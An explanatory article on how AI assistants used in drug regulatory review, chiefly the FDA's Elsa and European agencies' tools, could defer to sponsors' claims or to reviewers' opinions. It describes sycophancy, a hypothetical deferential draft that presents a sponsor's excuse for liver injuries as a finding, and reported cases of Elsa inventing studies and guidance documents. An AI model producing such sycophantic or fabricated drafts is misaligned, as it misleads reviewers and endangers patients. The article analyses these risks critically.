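# Risks of deferential AI assistance in drug regulatory review

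## How a drug is reviewed, and what deference by an AI assistant means

In drug regulatory review, a public authority decides whether a company may sell a medicine, for what use and with what warnings. The company, called the sponsor (European documents say "applicant"), runs or pays for the trials, then sends the authority the results and its argument for approval. Scientists at the authority, called reviewers at the US agency and assessors at European ones, test that argument against the data. In the United States the authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union the European Medicines Agency evaluates the drug and the European Commission grants the licence.

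Regulators now give these scientists assistants built on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise and draft. The US Food and Drug Administration's assistant is called Elsa. Such an assistant works on documents from a company with money at stake, for a user who may already hold an opinion. Its drafts could repeat the company's explanations or the user's opinion when the evidence supports neither. No public record links a wrong approval to an AI assistant, so any assessment of the risk has to rely on how reviews work, mistakes people made without AI, and experiments.

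### The steps of a review

In the United States, a sponsor usually meets with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before filing a new drug application (NDA). The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and can refuse an incomplete one. According to the FDA, the review team then has six to ten months to reach a decision, and the six-month goal applies only to priority drugs.

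Each member of the team examines one part of the application. According to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, medical officers review all the clinical studies. Statisticians check how the sponsor ran each study against the protocol and the analysis plan, and run their own analyses. Pharmacologists and toxicologists review the animal studies, clinical pharmacologists study how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and chemists, biologists and microbiologists look at manufacturing. A project manager deals with the sponsor and keeps the schedule. An older handbook page, FDA's *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes much of this work as an attempt to "confirm and validate" the sponsor's conclusion, often by redoing or extending the sponsor's analyses. For instance, a medical reviewer may disagree with the sponsor about including certain patients in the analysis and test the claim again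 without them.

Meanwhile the agency inspects the factories and reviews the label, the official text on how to use the drug. For some drugs it also convenes an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency does not have to follow the vote. Senior officials then either approve the drug or decline to approve it and list the problems in a complete response letter.

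The decision rests on the assessment report, the regulator's written evaluation. European assessors write theirs by day 80 of the procedure, and the sponsor receives a list of questions around day 120. The European Medicines Agency's *Revamp pilot report* (2026) explains that the templates for these reports now separate the facts the sponsor submitted from the assessor's judgement of them.

### What the sponsor sends

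The submission is the full set of data, study reports and summaries that a sponsor files. US regulations require it to contain both evidence and advocacy. Under the eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, the sponsor must supply data on each patient in the main studies. It must also supply the case report form, the record kept at the trial site, for every patient who died or who left a study because of an adverse event, "whether believed to be drug related or not". The sponsor must also discuss why the benefits exceed the risks.

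Sponsors follow an international format when they arrange the clinical material. In the European Medicines Agency's edition, *M4E(R2)* (2016), the sponsor writes a long Clinical Summary that should stick to facts and a short Clinical Overview that interprets them.

| Part of the submission | What it holds | Data or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | One patient's test results, dates and other medicines | Data, with the trial doctor's opinion on cause |
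| Tabulations | Data on each patient in each main study | Data, after the sponsor has sorted events into standard terms |
| Clinical study reports | The methods and results of one trial | Data and the sponsor's analysis |
| Clinical Summary | Results across all studies, usually 50 to 400 pages | Mostly data, in the sponsor's selection |
| Clinical Overview | What the results mean, in about 30 pages | Interpretation |
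| Proposed label | Uses, doses and warnings | The sponsor's claims |

In the Overview, sponsors must discuss the limitations of their studies and consider negative results. But they must also address any unresolved issue and explain why it should not prevent approval. A reader short of time will find, in 30 pages, the sponsor's answer to each doubt that the other documents might raise.

Tables of adverse events also depend on judgement. FDA's *Conducting a Clinical Safety Review of a New Product Application* (2005), which the agency replaced in December 2010, warned reviewers that sponsors and trial doctors sometimes classify an event under the wrong term. If one patient's swollen ankles are counted as "heart failure" and another's as "metabolic abnormality", the tally of heart failure comes out too low. The agency therefore told reviewers to check case report forms or hospital records for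 important events, as well as the sponsor's narrative, and to keep the sponsor's conclusions visibly separate from their own. It expected little help from the trial doctors' opinions on cause that sponsors pass on, because doctors usually form them at the time of the event, relying on what the sponsor has told them about side effects and without seeing the whole safety database.

### What a language model does with these documents

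A language model produces text one fragment at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, selecting one and adding it to the text. When a reviewer asks for a summary of liver safety, the model computes these probabilities from the request, any documents supplied by the reviewer or a search tool, and the words generated so far. If the submission is too long to supply whole, a search step selects the passages that best match the question, and the model has no access to the rest. Generating a sentence does not in itself involve checking that it is true. A capable model can compare a narrative with a laboratory table if both are in the input and the instructions call for the comparison. But a question about liver safety will tend to match the sponsor's paragraph on liver safety better than a column of enzyme readings, and that paragraph is already written as a summary.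 Shortening it is probably the easiest way to produce a fluent answer.

### Deference and its two directions

Deference means adopting another party's claim because of who made it or how they phrased it, without evidence that justifies it. Here the term describes a model's output and doesn't imply that the model feels respect or timidity. One way to test for deference is to keep the evidence the same and change the source. Suppose a draft describes an injury as unrelated to the drug when the file includes the sponsor's opinion, but as possibly related when that opinion is deleted. The opinion has then changed a conclusion that should depend only on the data.

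An assistant can defer to the sponsor's text by repeating the company's explanations, emphasis and spin in its draft. Spin is wording that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data warrant. For example, it would be spin to write "generally well tolerated" above a table showing that one patient in five stopped treatment because of side effects.

An assistant can also defer to the reviewer, or to someone above the reviewer. A reviewer might paste in the minutes of a meeting at which a director called the drug badly needed, and get back a draft that leans towards approval although the patient data have not changed. FDA procedure has long allowed reviewers to disagree with a superior. Under FDA's *Clinical Review Template* (2004), a medical reviewer who disagreed with the team leader recorded their own conclusions, and the leader wrote a separate review. Gaffney (2012) reports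 in *Revised FDA Manual Provides Statistical Reviewers with Standardized Template* that statistical reviewers had the same protection. Separate reviews help the official who signs the decision only if each author has weighed the evidence. An assistant that agrees with whoever is using it could give the reviewer and the leader each a well-argued draft for their own view, and the file would then record their disagreement without showing which conclusion the data support.

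### An invented example: three liver injuries

Liver injury makes a good test case because very few patients can decide the matter. In the half-century before FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), it led to more safety withdrawals than any other single cause. Drugs that destroy the liver usually do so in one patient in 10,000 or fewer, too rarely to show up in a trial programme of a few thousand. Reviewers look instead for a milder warning, which the agency calls Hy's Law. It has three components:

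- More patients on the drug than on placebo have an enzyme such as ALT, which leaks from damaged liver cells, at three or more times the upper limit of normal.
- At least one of these patients also has bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears, above twice the limit, with no sign of a blocked bile duct.
- Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis or another medicine.

The FDA regards one such case as worrisome and two as highly predictive of severe injury once many more people take the drug. Because the last component excludes cases with another explanation, a sponsor who blames another medicine removes the case from the count.

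Suppose a sponsor applies to market a new tablet for arthritis. In its trial, 2,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo. ALT rises above three times the limit in 50 patients on the drug (2.5 percent) and 8 on placebo (0.8 percent). Three patients on the drug, and none on placebo, also have bilirubin above twice the limit without signs of a blocked duct. In the Clinical Overview, the sponsor attributes all three injuries to other medicines: paracetamol, a statin (a cholesterol drug) and an antibiotic.

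The case report forms show that the patient on paracetamol had taken an overdose two days before the injury. The patient on the statin had used it for four years with normal liver tests, tested negative for viral hepatitis, and recovered after stopping the trial drug while still taking the statin. The patient on the antibiotic started it nine days after the liver tests first rose, and the form records no hepatitis test.

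A reviewer asks for a paragraph on liver safety. A deferential assistant might write:

> Three patients (0.15 percent) had raised liver enzymes together with raised bilirubin. All three were taking other medicines with known effects on the liver, which account for the injuries. The trial shows no sign that the drug harms the liver.

An independent assistant might write:

> Three of 2,000 patients on the drug, and none of 1,000 on placebo, had ALT above three times and bilirubin above twice the upper limit of normal. The sponsor attributes all three cases to other medicines, but the case report forms support this only for the patient who took a paracetamol overdose. The patient on a statin recovered without stopping it, and the liver tests of the patient on an antibiotic rose before the first dose of the antibiotic. The file has no hepatitis results for the patient on the antibiotic, so the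 reviewer should request them. High ALT was also about three times as common on the drug as on placebo.

The figures in the deferential paragraph are correct, but the words "which account for" present the sponsor's opinion as a finding, without naming the sponsor. The independent paragraph leaves the question open and identifies the test that would help to settle it. If the missing hepatitis results are negative and no other cause is found, two unexplained cases remain among 2,000 patients, or one in 1,000. Under the FDA's rule of thumb, fatal injuries and transplants would occur at about a tenth of that rate, or in roughly one user in 10,000. If the results show acute hepatitis, one unexplained case remains and the estimate halves.

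Even a reviewer who accepted all three of the sponsor's explanations could not conclude that the drug is safe for the liver. If the true rate of such cases is 1 in *n*, the chance of seeing none among 3*n* patients is (1 − 1/*n*)^(3*n*), or about 5 percent. Zero cases in 2,000 patients therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 670. By the same rule of thumb, which puts the rate of severe injury at about a tenth of the rate of such cases, severe injury could still affect one user in 6,700.

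Real drugs have followed both paths. Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, showed two Hy's Law cases in about 1,000 patients. The FDA did not approve it, and a study in Portugal later revealed fatal liver injuries. Bromfenac, a painkiller, also had two cases, among 1,195 patients. The agency approved it in July 1997 for short-term use only, but doctors prescribed it for longer. It left the market in June 1998 after reports of deaths and transplants. With azaribine, an arthritis drug, the FDA wrongly accepted an innocent explanation. Some trial patients had developed clots in their arteries, but the agency approved the drug because such clots seemed more common in people with rheumatoid arthritis. It came off the market soon afterwards, when patients developed clots in unusual places, such as the artery of a finger.

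### Errors that resemble deference

Hallucination is plausible model output that is invented or contradicts its source. If the draft reported a positive hepatitis B test for the patient on the antibiotic, that would be a hallucination, since the file contains no such test. Anyone who compared the draft with the file could catch it. Someone making the same comparison can miss deference, because the sponsor's explanation is in the file. To see the problem, a checker has to read the case report forms as well as the Clinical Overview.

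Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, an assistant might agree with one reviewer that the symptoms in a file look like side effects of other medicines, then agree with a colleague who suggests that the trial drug caused them. Sycophancy is a form of deference to the reviewer, who is the user. An assistant that defers to the sponsor's text or to a director's remark in meeting minutes can be deferential without being sycophantic, because neither the sponsor nor the director is the user.

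Automation bias, by contrast, is people's tendency to accept what a machine reports, or fails to report, without an adequate check. Suppose the assistant lists two of the three liver cases and the reviewer never looks for another. The model made the error by omitting a case, and the reviewer missed it because of automation bias. A deferential draft does the most harm when the reviewer has this bias, since a reviewer who opened the three case report forms would correct the paragraph in minutes.

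### Agreement with a correct claim, and errors against a drug

Agreeing with the sponsor is fine when the sponsor is right. The independent draft accepts the company's account of the paracetamol overdose, and an assistant that rejected it out of general suspicion of drug companies would be prejudiced against the sponsor instead of in its favor.

Deference can also lead to a wrongful refusal, which keeps a useful medicine from patients. If the reviewer believes that the arthritis drug is toxic and says so in the request, a sycophantic draft might count all three injuries against the drug and leave out the overdose. John Senior, an FDA scientist, warned in Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA Open To Revising Guidance On Drug-Induced Liver Injury* that good drugs can be blamed for liver damage if sponsors do not fully explore other explanations. Even deference to the sponsor's own documents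 can count against its drug. In one of the FDA's examples of bad sorting, a trial doctor writes "acute liver failure" for a patient who only had a raised ALT, and the sponsor files the case under that term. An assistant that accepted the term without checking it would wrongly report a liver failure.

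## Elsa, the AI assistant of the US Food and Drug Administration

All FDA employees, from scientific reviewers to factory inspectors, can use Elsa. The agency launched it in June 2025 and, since May 2026, has been connecting it to the databases that hold sponsors' submissions. Most public information about Elsa comes from the agency's announcements, officials' speeches and a handful of employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. These accounts contain a good deal about Elsa's features and early mistakes but almost nothing about deference.

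### Pilot and launch

In May 2025 Marty Makary, the FDA's new commissioner, ordered all the agency's centres to start using AI in scientific reviews and set 30 June as the deadline for "full integration". The order followed a pilot with reviewers. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted at the time that the FDA had not said which products or tasks the pilot covered.

The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June and said that staff were already using it to speed up the review of clinical protocols, the written plans for trials, and to pick targets for inspection. It could also summarise adverse events, compare drug labels and write code for databases. Some employees had doubts from the first day and told the health news site STAT that the pilot had so far only tested summaries of texts, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025).

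Makary's evidence of time saved was an anecdote. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes a video in which he said a reviewer had told him that two to three days of work now took six minutes. He did not name the work or say whether the six minutes included checking the result. On 10 June, he and Vinay Prasad, then head of the centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products, published a more ambitious plan. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* reported that they wanted AI to make a "first-pass" over applications, which can run to more than 500,000 pages. With files that long, the first pass would influence which pages a reviewer opens.

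*FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), a column for companies that run clinical trials, reports that the consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa from an earlier tool called CDER-GPT. Elsa uses a search step to pick passages for its language model, which was at first Anthropic's Claude. Law360 identified the version as Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose public training data stopped in April 2024.

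Accounts differ on where the original Elsa ran. The agency's launch announcement mentions only a "GovCloud environment", but the FDA told Axios that it had used Amazon Web Services' GovCloud, a service for sensitive government data. Chew and Yang name the same host. Some later descriptions place the first version on Google's cloud, probably because the May 2026 announcement of Elsa 4.0 places the current version there. The agency was still using the word "GovCloud" in December 2025, so it most likely moved Elsa to Google's cloud in the following months, around the time it replaced the model.

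### Invented studies and guidance documents

The first accounts from staff were mixed. One reviewer told Al-Faruque that they had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa whether the reports departed from international standards, and found "two minor mistakes" when checking the answers. When two senior officials asked general questions, Elsa named a former commissioner as the current one and identified someone who had left in 2021 as chief counsel.

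Later that month, the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it forces citations when staff work on documents. RAPS reported in *FDA* (2025) that he then limited the claim to users who searched document libraries with forced citations, and said that without them Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because a model can cite a real document and still misstate what is in it.

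CNN reported on Elsa in July 2025 after speaking to six current and former FDA employees. Three said that Elsa invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Gizmodo, while three had found it helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries. One warned that anything employees don't have time to double-check is unreliable. Some staff said that checking its output took them extra time, according to Futurism.

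In NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, a reviewer described a similar problem with guidance documents, which tell companies what the FDA expects of them. Elsa had produced such a believable quotation from a guidance document that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document, which did not exist. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies when those letters cite guidance. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law and got a broken link.

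Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reported that Walsh conceded Elsa was "no different" from other language models in this respect. A spokesperson for the health department, the FDA's parent, told NOTUS that all such models hallucinate, and that the agency had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. The spokesperson also said that earlier in-house models had failed and that Elsa had markedly improved efficiency.

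These employees caught a missing study, a dead link and a guidance nobody could find, all errors that a search could expose. Forced citations help with such errors, but they would not have exposed the deferential paragraph about three liver injuries in the invented arthritis trial, because its claim that other medicines "account for the injuries" could carry an accurate citation to the sponsor's Clinical Overview. None of the employees described deference of this kind. Their complaints date from the summer of 2025 and concern a model that the agency has since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often Elsa invents things now.

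### Agentic tools and the hours saved

On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all employees agentic tools for voluntary use. These are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps in a row. Such a tool could, for example, find every death in a trial, open those patients' records and draft a table of causes. The agency's list of tasks for the tools included pre-market reviews and "review validation", a term it did not explain.

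In a March 2026 interview, *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency* (Healthcare Brew, 2026), Makary said reviewers already had an "AI reviewer tool" and agentic tools with buttons for particular tasks. Staff had proposed 181 further uses, which the agency had not implemented. He said AI was doing tedious work such as checking that an application was complete, which he called "extremely low risk", and was not deciding whether to approve a drug. He hoped to cut the completeness check from 60 days to two minutes.

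A completeness check carries little risk of deference, because a required part is either in the file or missing. But Makary also said that AI helps reviewers look for safety signals. In that search, the sponsor's opinion can change the count of cases, as it did with the liver injuries in the arthritis example.

Makary said Elsa had saved a total of 17,000 hours, or about 1.2 hours per employee across a workforce that Healthcare Brew puts at more than 14,000. He did not say how long the measurement period was, only that it began after the end of June 2025, or whether the total allowed for time spent checking Elsa's output. If Elsa typically saved two to three working days per task, as in his launch anecdote, about 700 to 1,100 tasks would account for the whole total, so savings that large can't have been common, even if the anecdote is true.

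### From Claude to Gemini

Elsa lost its original model, Claude, because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude without restrictions, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The following Monday, the health department cut off its employees' direct access to Claude, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. Claude still worked inside Elsa that day, but a banner on an internal FDA site announced that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model.

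One FDA employee told NOTUS that there was no substitute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer version than the one Elsa launched with, in study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical coding. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee feared that the switch would erase 18 months of work. The department confirmed that Claude was off-limits but did not answer questions about the effect on the FDA's work before Fierce Biotech published *HHS bans Claude AI tool*.

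Chew and Yang argue that the agency could not swap one model for another without rebuilding and retesting the whole chain, because its engineers had tuned the search step and the standing instructions to Claude. A review that began under one model and ended under the other might also contain inconsistent analysis, which a company could use to challenge the decision in court.

The same reasoning applies to deference, because models differ in how readily they agree with a user and how closely they follow a source's wording. Standing instructions that restrain one model may be less effective on another. Reviewers who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have had to learn Gemini's weaknesses from scratch, and any private test of Claude for these habits would have needed repeating.

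### Elsa 4.0 and direct access to agency data

On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which by then ran on Google's cloud. It can generate documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text and search the web through a restricted channel. Employees can also build custom agents. The agency announced at the same time that it had merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), and had begun to connect Elsa to it. Walsh said that staff used to bring data to Elsa, but that it now "sits on top of our data".

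According to the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS, Elsa had no access to agency files in the summer of 2025 because of concerns about patient privacy. A reviewer who wanted help with liver safety had to choose documents, upload them to a chat and ask a question. This was slow, and a reviewer who uploaded only the sponsor's Clinical Overview would get back only the sponsor's account. But the reviewer at least knew which documents the answer came from, having chosen and uploaded each one.

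With HALO connected, the reviewer types the question and a search step chooses the passages. This could make deference less likely, because a search across the whole submission can reach case report forms that a busy reviewer would never have uploaded, including the one showing that the patient on the antibiotic fell ill before taking it. It could also make deference harder to notice, because the search may favour the sponsor's ready-made summary, and a reviewer who did not choose the documents may not think about what is missing. Which effect is larger depends on how the agency has set up the search, which it has not published.

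It is also unclear how far the connection has progressed. The FDA said in May that it had begun the work, and Walsh said that Elsa would "soon" become the main way into the agency's systems. Patients' electronic health records were not part of the platform, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, Turow's account of a food and drug law conference held that month. Turow, who writes for the law firm Skadden, adds that the FDA is not allowed to use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. The old, clumsy systems helped keep sponsors' files separate, and a single search across all the files could accidentally mix information from different sponsors.

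Elsa and the agentic tools are now used in several parts of a drug review. In the table below, the first two columns come from the agency's statements and Makary's interview. The third is an inference from how reviews work, since nobody has documented the errors it lists in practice.

| Task | Status | How deference could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that an application is complete | Under way or planned in March 2026 | Little opportunity |
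| Reviewing trial protocols | In use since June 2025 | The draft repeats the sponsor's reasons for choosing a weak comparison or a convenient outcome |
| Summarising adverse events | Available since June 2025 | The summary adopts the sponsor's terms and its opinions on cause |
| Comparing labels | Available since June 2025 | Little opportunity in comparing words, more in judging whether data support a claim |
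| Searching submissions | Integration began in May 2026 | The search returns the sponsor's summary and misses the patient's record |
| Analysing data and generating documents | Available since May 2026 | The request contains the reviewer's opinion, and the output supports it |
| "Review validation" | Announced in December 2025 | The tool approves a draft because the draft is fluent and confident |

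The agency has said too little about the last task, validation. It may mean checking a finished review against the patient data, which could catch a deferential draft, or asking a model whether the review reads well and cites its sources, a test that a deferential draft would pass.

### How many reviewers use AI

In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress, "We now have over 90% of reviewers at FDA using AI". The Washington Examiner quotes the statement, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that he made it to the House Ways and Means Committee. In the quoted passage Kennedy does not say what counts as use, so the figure might include both a reviewer who once had AI put meeting minutes into bullet points and one who drafts safety assessments with Elsa every day. He also said "AI" and not "Elsa", and his department offers its staff other chatbots. "Reviewers at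 FDA" could include people who assess medical devices or tobacco.

Use of Elsa has probably grown, but the available figures don't establish a trend because they measure different things. Walsh told RAPS in June 2025 that about 6,000 employees were using Elsa each week, or roughly four in ten if the workforce was a little over 14,000. In December the FDA said, citing internal data, that more than 70 percent of staff used it voluntarily, but gave no time period. Kennedy's later percentage covers only reviewers. The number of separate AI uses that the agency reports rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), but that figure counts projects rather than users.

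A more useful figure for judging the risk of deference would be the share of assessment reports that contain text or analysis from an AI tool, broken down by section. The agency has not released this figure.

### What officials said at the May 2026 conference

Officials were more candid at the law conference than in the press releases. Steven Musser, the associate commissioner for human food research, said that AI tools do not interpret the quality or nuance of scientific evidence. In the example Turow reports, a tool might count 100 papers that find a substance dangerous and three that do not, without assessing which studies were better designed. Turow adds that the same question can produce different answers at different times.

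Musser's point is too sweeping if taken literally, because a current language model can compare two trials for sample size, randomisation and missing patients if it is asked to and given the study reports. But Musser is an official who works with these tools and was describing what they produce in ordinary use, when a hurried reviewer will often not ask for such a comparison.

Musser was talking about published research on toxic substances, which comes from many laboratories. In a drug submission, one company writes nearly all the text. Its explanation for a liver injury can appear in the patient narrative, the study report, the Clinical Summary and the Clinical Overview, while the date that contradicts it appears only once, on a case report form. A tool that treats repetition as support would count four statements against one, although all four come from the same company.

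The variation between answers also creates the opposite risk. A reviewer who dislikes the first answer can ask again, perhaps hinting at what the answer should be, and keep the version they prefer. Unless the agency stores and examines the discarded versions, a colleague reading the final draft would see only an opinion that appears well supported.

Tiffany Branch, who directs the office of management and enterprise services, acknowledged at the same event that AI has its own biases, as human reviewers do. Branch was speaking about letters on drug promotion, and officials conceded that staff use AI in that work. According to Turow, officials also told companies to expect the agency to use AI on their submissions.

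Turow advises companies to run a submission through their own AI tools before filing, so they can find and address the issues the FDA's tools are likely to flag. This may improve submissions, since a company that notices a missing hepatitis test can order one. But it also lets a company find out which explanation stops a model from raising a concern, and put that explanation where a search will retrieve it. Sponsors have always written for their reviewers, but they can now also test drafts on a close approximation of the FDA's tool, because the models behind Elsa are commercial products.

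### The case for the tool

Officials at the conference said that FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, earlier decisions and submissions before they could assess anything. If Elsa halved that work, a reviewer would gain ten hours in a 40-hour week. Makary's total implies only 1.2 hours per employee, but it predates Elsa's connection to HALO, which removes some of the uploading and searching.

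Those hours could help FDA reviewers defer less to sponsors. Reviewers have always been free to open case report forms and hospital records but have usually lacked the time. Robert Califf, who ran the agency under two earlier presidents, told NOTUS that AI could free reviewers from tedious tasks to spend more time with companies and look for fabricated data. He worried about conflicts of interest with technology firms but was "very enthusiastic" about the direction. The reviewer who had stopped trusting Elsa with guidance documents also expected a productive collaboration in the long run.

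Reviews done without AI would not be independent of the sponsor either, because people read long files selectively and naturally start with the sponsor's Overview. A good assistant might find cases that no human would have reached if asked to list every patient whose record conflicts with the sponsor's narrative, but it might repeat that narrative if asked for a summary. Elsa's value for drug safety therefore depends heavily on what reviewers ask it to do and on whether managers let them spend the time it saves on the data, although Makary mostly talked about speed.

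### What is still undocumented

There is no public record of an approval or refusal that relied on Elsa. This is weak evidence that none did, because a reviewer who pastes one of Elsa's summaries into an assessment report and edits it may leave no sign that outsiders could recognise.

The FDA has not published how often reviewers correct Elsa's output. It says that human experts verify everything that goes into and comes out of the tool, but without a correction rate, the public cannot tell whether they find errors. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the checks are superficial. To tell which, the FDA would have to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The closest thing to a public measurement comes from a reviewer who found two minor mistakes in 2025 but did not say how many answers were correct.

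The FDA has not reported any test of Elsa for sycophancy. The officials at the conference mentioned REN Bench, an internal framework that compares model outputs with the agency's own datasets, but Turow does not say whether it covers agreement with the user. A basic sycophancy test would take little effort. Testers would give Elsa the same patient records twice, once with a note that the reviewer believes the drug is safe and once with a note that the reviewer believes it is toxic, and compare the two drafts.

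Al-Faruque reported that in 2025, when an official asked Elsa who Kennedy was, it described his public statements on vaccines as conflicting with scientific consensus and the agency's positions. This is weak evidence of how Elsa would respond if a reviewer pasted in a memo from the secretary, because the model's training data ended before Kennedy took office and the official had not expressed an opinion for it to agree with.

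### New leaders and empty posts

Most of the people who built and promoted Elsa have left. Makary resigned in May 2026, the month Elsa 4.0 was released. By late July, Walsh had also left, as had Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, who had explained the system's design at the conference. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led or governed the agency's AI work.

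In September the FDA appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI and permanent directors for its drug and biologics centres, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. Trump had nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner in August, but her nomination was withdrawn in November. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December. Kennedy replaced him with Sara Brenner, who had previously served as acting commissioner, and named Jeffrey Vacirca deputy commissioner for drugs, according to RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term.

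Since 16 November the FDA (2026) has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, under an executive order that applies to all federal agencies. The new name covers the same tools and does not indicate how capable they are. In a drug review, "super intelligence" would therefore refer to software such as Elsa. The FDA does not appear to have released a new version of Elsa since May, or to have published an evaluation of any version.

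Staffing may matter more to reviewers than any of these appointments. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A reviewer covering for absent colleagues has more reason to ask Elsa for a summary and less time to read the case report forms it summarizes.

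## European agencies: AI tools and reports pre-filled by companies

The FDA gave its whole staff one general assistant. Regulators in the European Union, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) shares the assessment of drugs with national agencies, have instead built a set of narrower tools, mostly for searching. EMA has also run a pilot in which sponsors wrote part of the assessment report. The pilot involved no AI, but it produced figures on how much company wording stays in a regulator's document. Those figures are relevant to AI because a language model drafting from a submission would start from the same wording.

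### Scientific Explorer

EMA launched Scientific Explorer, a search engine for precedents, in March 2024 for its own staff, its committee members and assessors at national agencies. An assessor who wants to know how regulators have dealt with an unusual trial design can search their letters advising companies on trials. A later release added the public assessment reports on new medicines.

According to EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), the agency gives a fixed set of prompts, or written instructions, to a private version of an OpenAI model. Before anyone searches, the model extracts the same categories of information from every document. The search engine uses these extracts to find documents, which assessors then open themselves. EMA states that it does not use AI to generate text for the procedure.

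To check the extracts, staff at EMA and national agencies took the same information out of a set of documents by hand. They summarised the comparison in an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of extracted items that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of correct items that the model found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.89 would mean that about one in nine extracted items was wrong and the model missed about one in nine of the items it should have extracted. EMA reworded some prompts to raise the scores and does not say whether it then repeated the test on new documents, so performance on other letters may be a little lower.

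A wrong extract can cause an assessor to miss a useful precedent, but the error is unlikely to reach an assessment report if assessors follow the advice to read the source. The documents also come from regulators, so a search does not return a sponsor's argument, as it might when Elsa searches a submission. Some company wording can still appear in the results, because assessors often copy factual passages from submissions into the reports that the public versions are based on.

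Finland's medicines agency planned a similar safeguard for its own search engine, which covers both confidential and public documents. The tool answers questions and returns links to documents, and EMA's *2024 AI Observatory* (2025) notes that staff will use the linked documents, not the model's answer, as the reference.

### REGULUS and the Swedish toolbox

Sweden's Medical Products Agency has gone further towards tools that write. It shares a web-based toolbox, AI@MPA, with the rest of the European network. *AI@MPA toolbox*, by Doyle, a data scientist at the agency, lists 24 agencies as users. Several of the tools only search. M-RECON, for instance, compares a document from a submission with guidelines and earlier public assessment reports, and returns the closest matches.

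REGULUS, short for "regulatory universal support", generates text. The Swedish Academy of Pharmaceutical Sciences' *Program Nordic Regulatory Affairs Meeting Oct 1 2025* (2025) announced it as a newly launched system to support assessors. It runs on the agency's own servers and uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The regulatory assistant in REGULUS searches for passages and uses them to answer questions about European and US rules, much as Elsa does. Doyle recommends it for finding information in particular documents but not for comparing many documents. The system also includes a general chatbot, which the agency suggests for tasks such as explaining an unfamiliar scientific concept or checking the language of a short text.

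Deference is more likely with the document assistant. An assessor can upload a document and ask for a summary, or upload two and ask how well they agree. The limit is about 75,000 words, so a sponsor's 30-page Clinical Overview fits easily, but the case report forms from a trial with thousands of patients do not. As with Elsa, an assessor who uploaded only the Overview would probably get back the company's account. If the assessor also uploaded a patient's case report form and asked where the two conflict, the assistant might find a contradiction, such as the one about the statin in the invented arthritis trial.

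Doyle, one of the Swedish specialists, advises colleagues to choose tasks where a "90% right" answer is a good start, not tasks with a 10 percent risk of catastrophic failure, and to beware of "imitation of work". In *AI in clinical trials*, Westman, the agency's head of AI, advises using models where the output has value in itself, not where it stands in for something else, such as an assessment. A translation is useful however it was produced, but an assessment report is useful because somebody has weighed the evidence, and a model can produce the report without anybody having done so.

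Westman also describes RADAR, a Swedish tool that bypasses the sponsor's prose. The assessor types a question in ordinary language, a model turns it into code in the statistical language R, and the code runs on the trial's datasets. If an assessor asked for every patient with high ALT and high bilirubin, RADAR should list all three patients in the arthritis trial, whatever the sponsor wrote about them. However, the sponsor still prepares the datasets, which can include variables it calculated or classified. The code may also contain mistakes, but a statistician can check it line by line.

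### From searching to drafting

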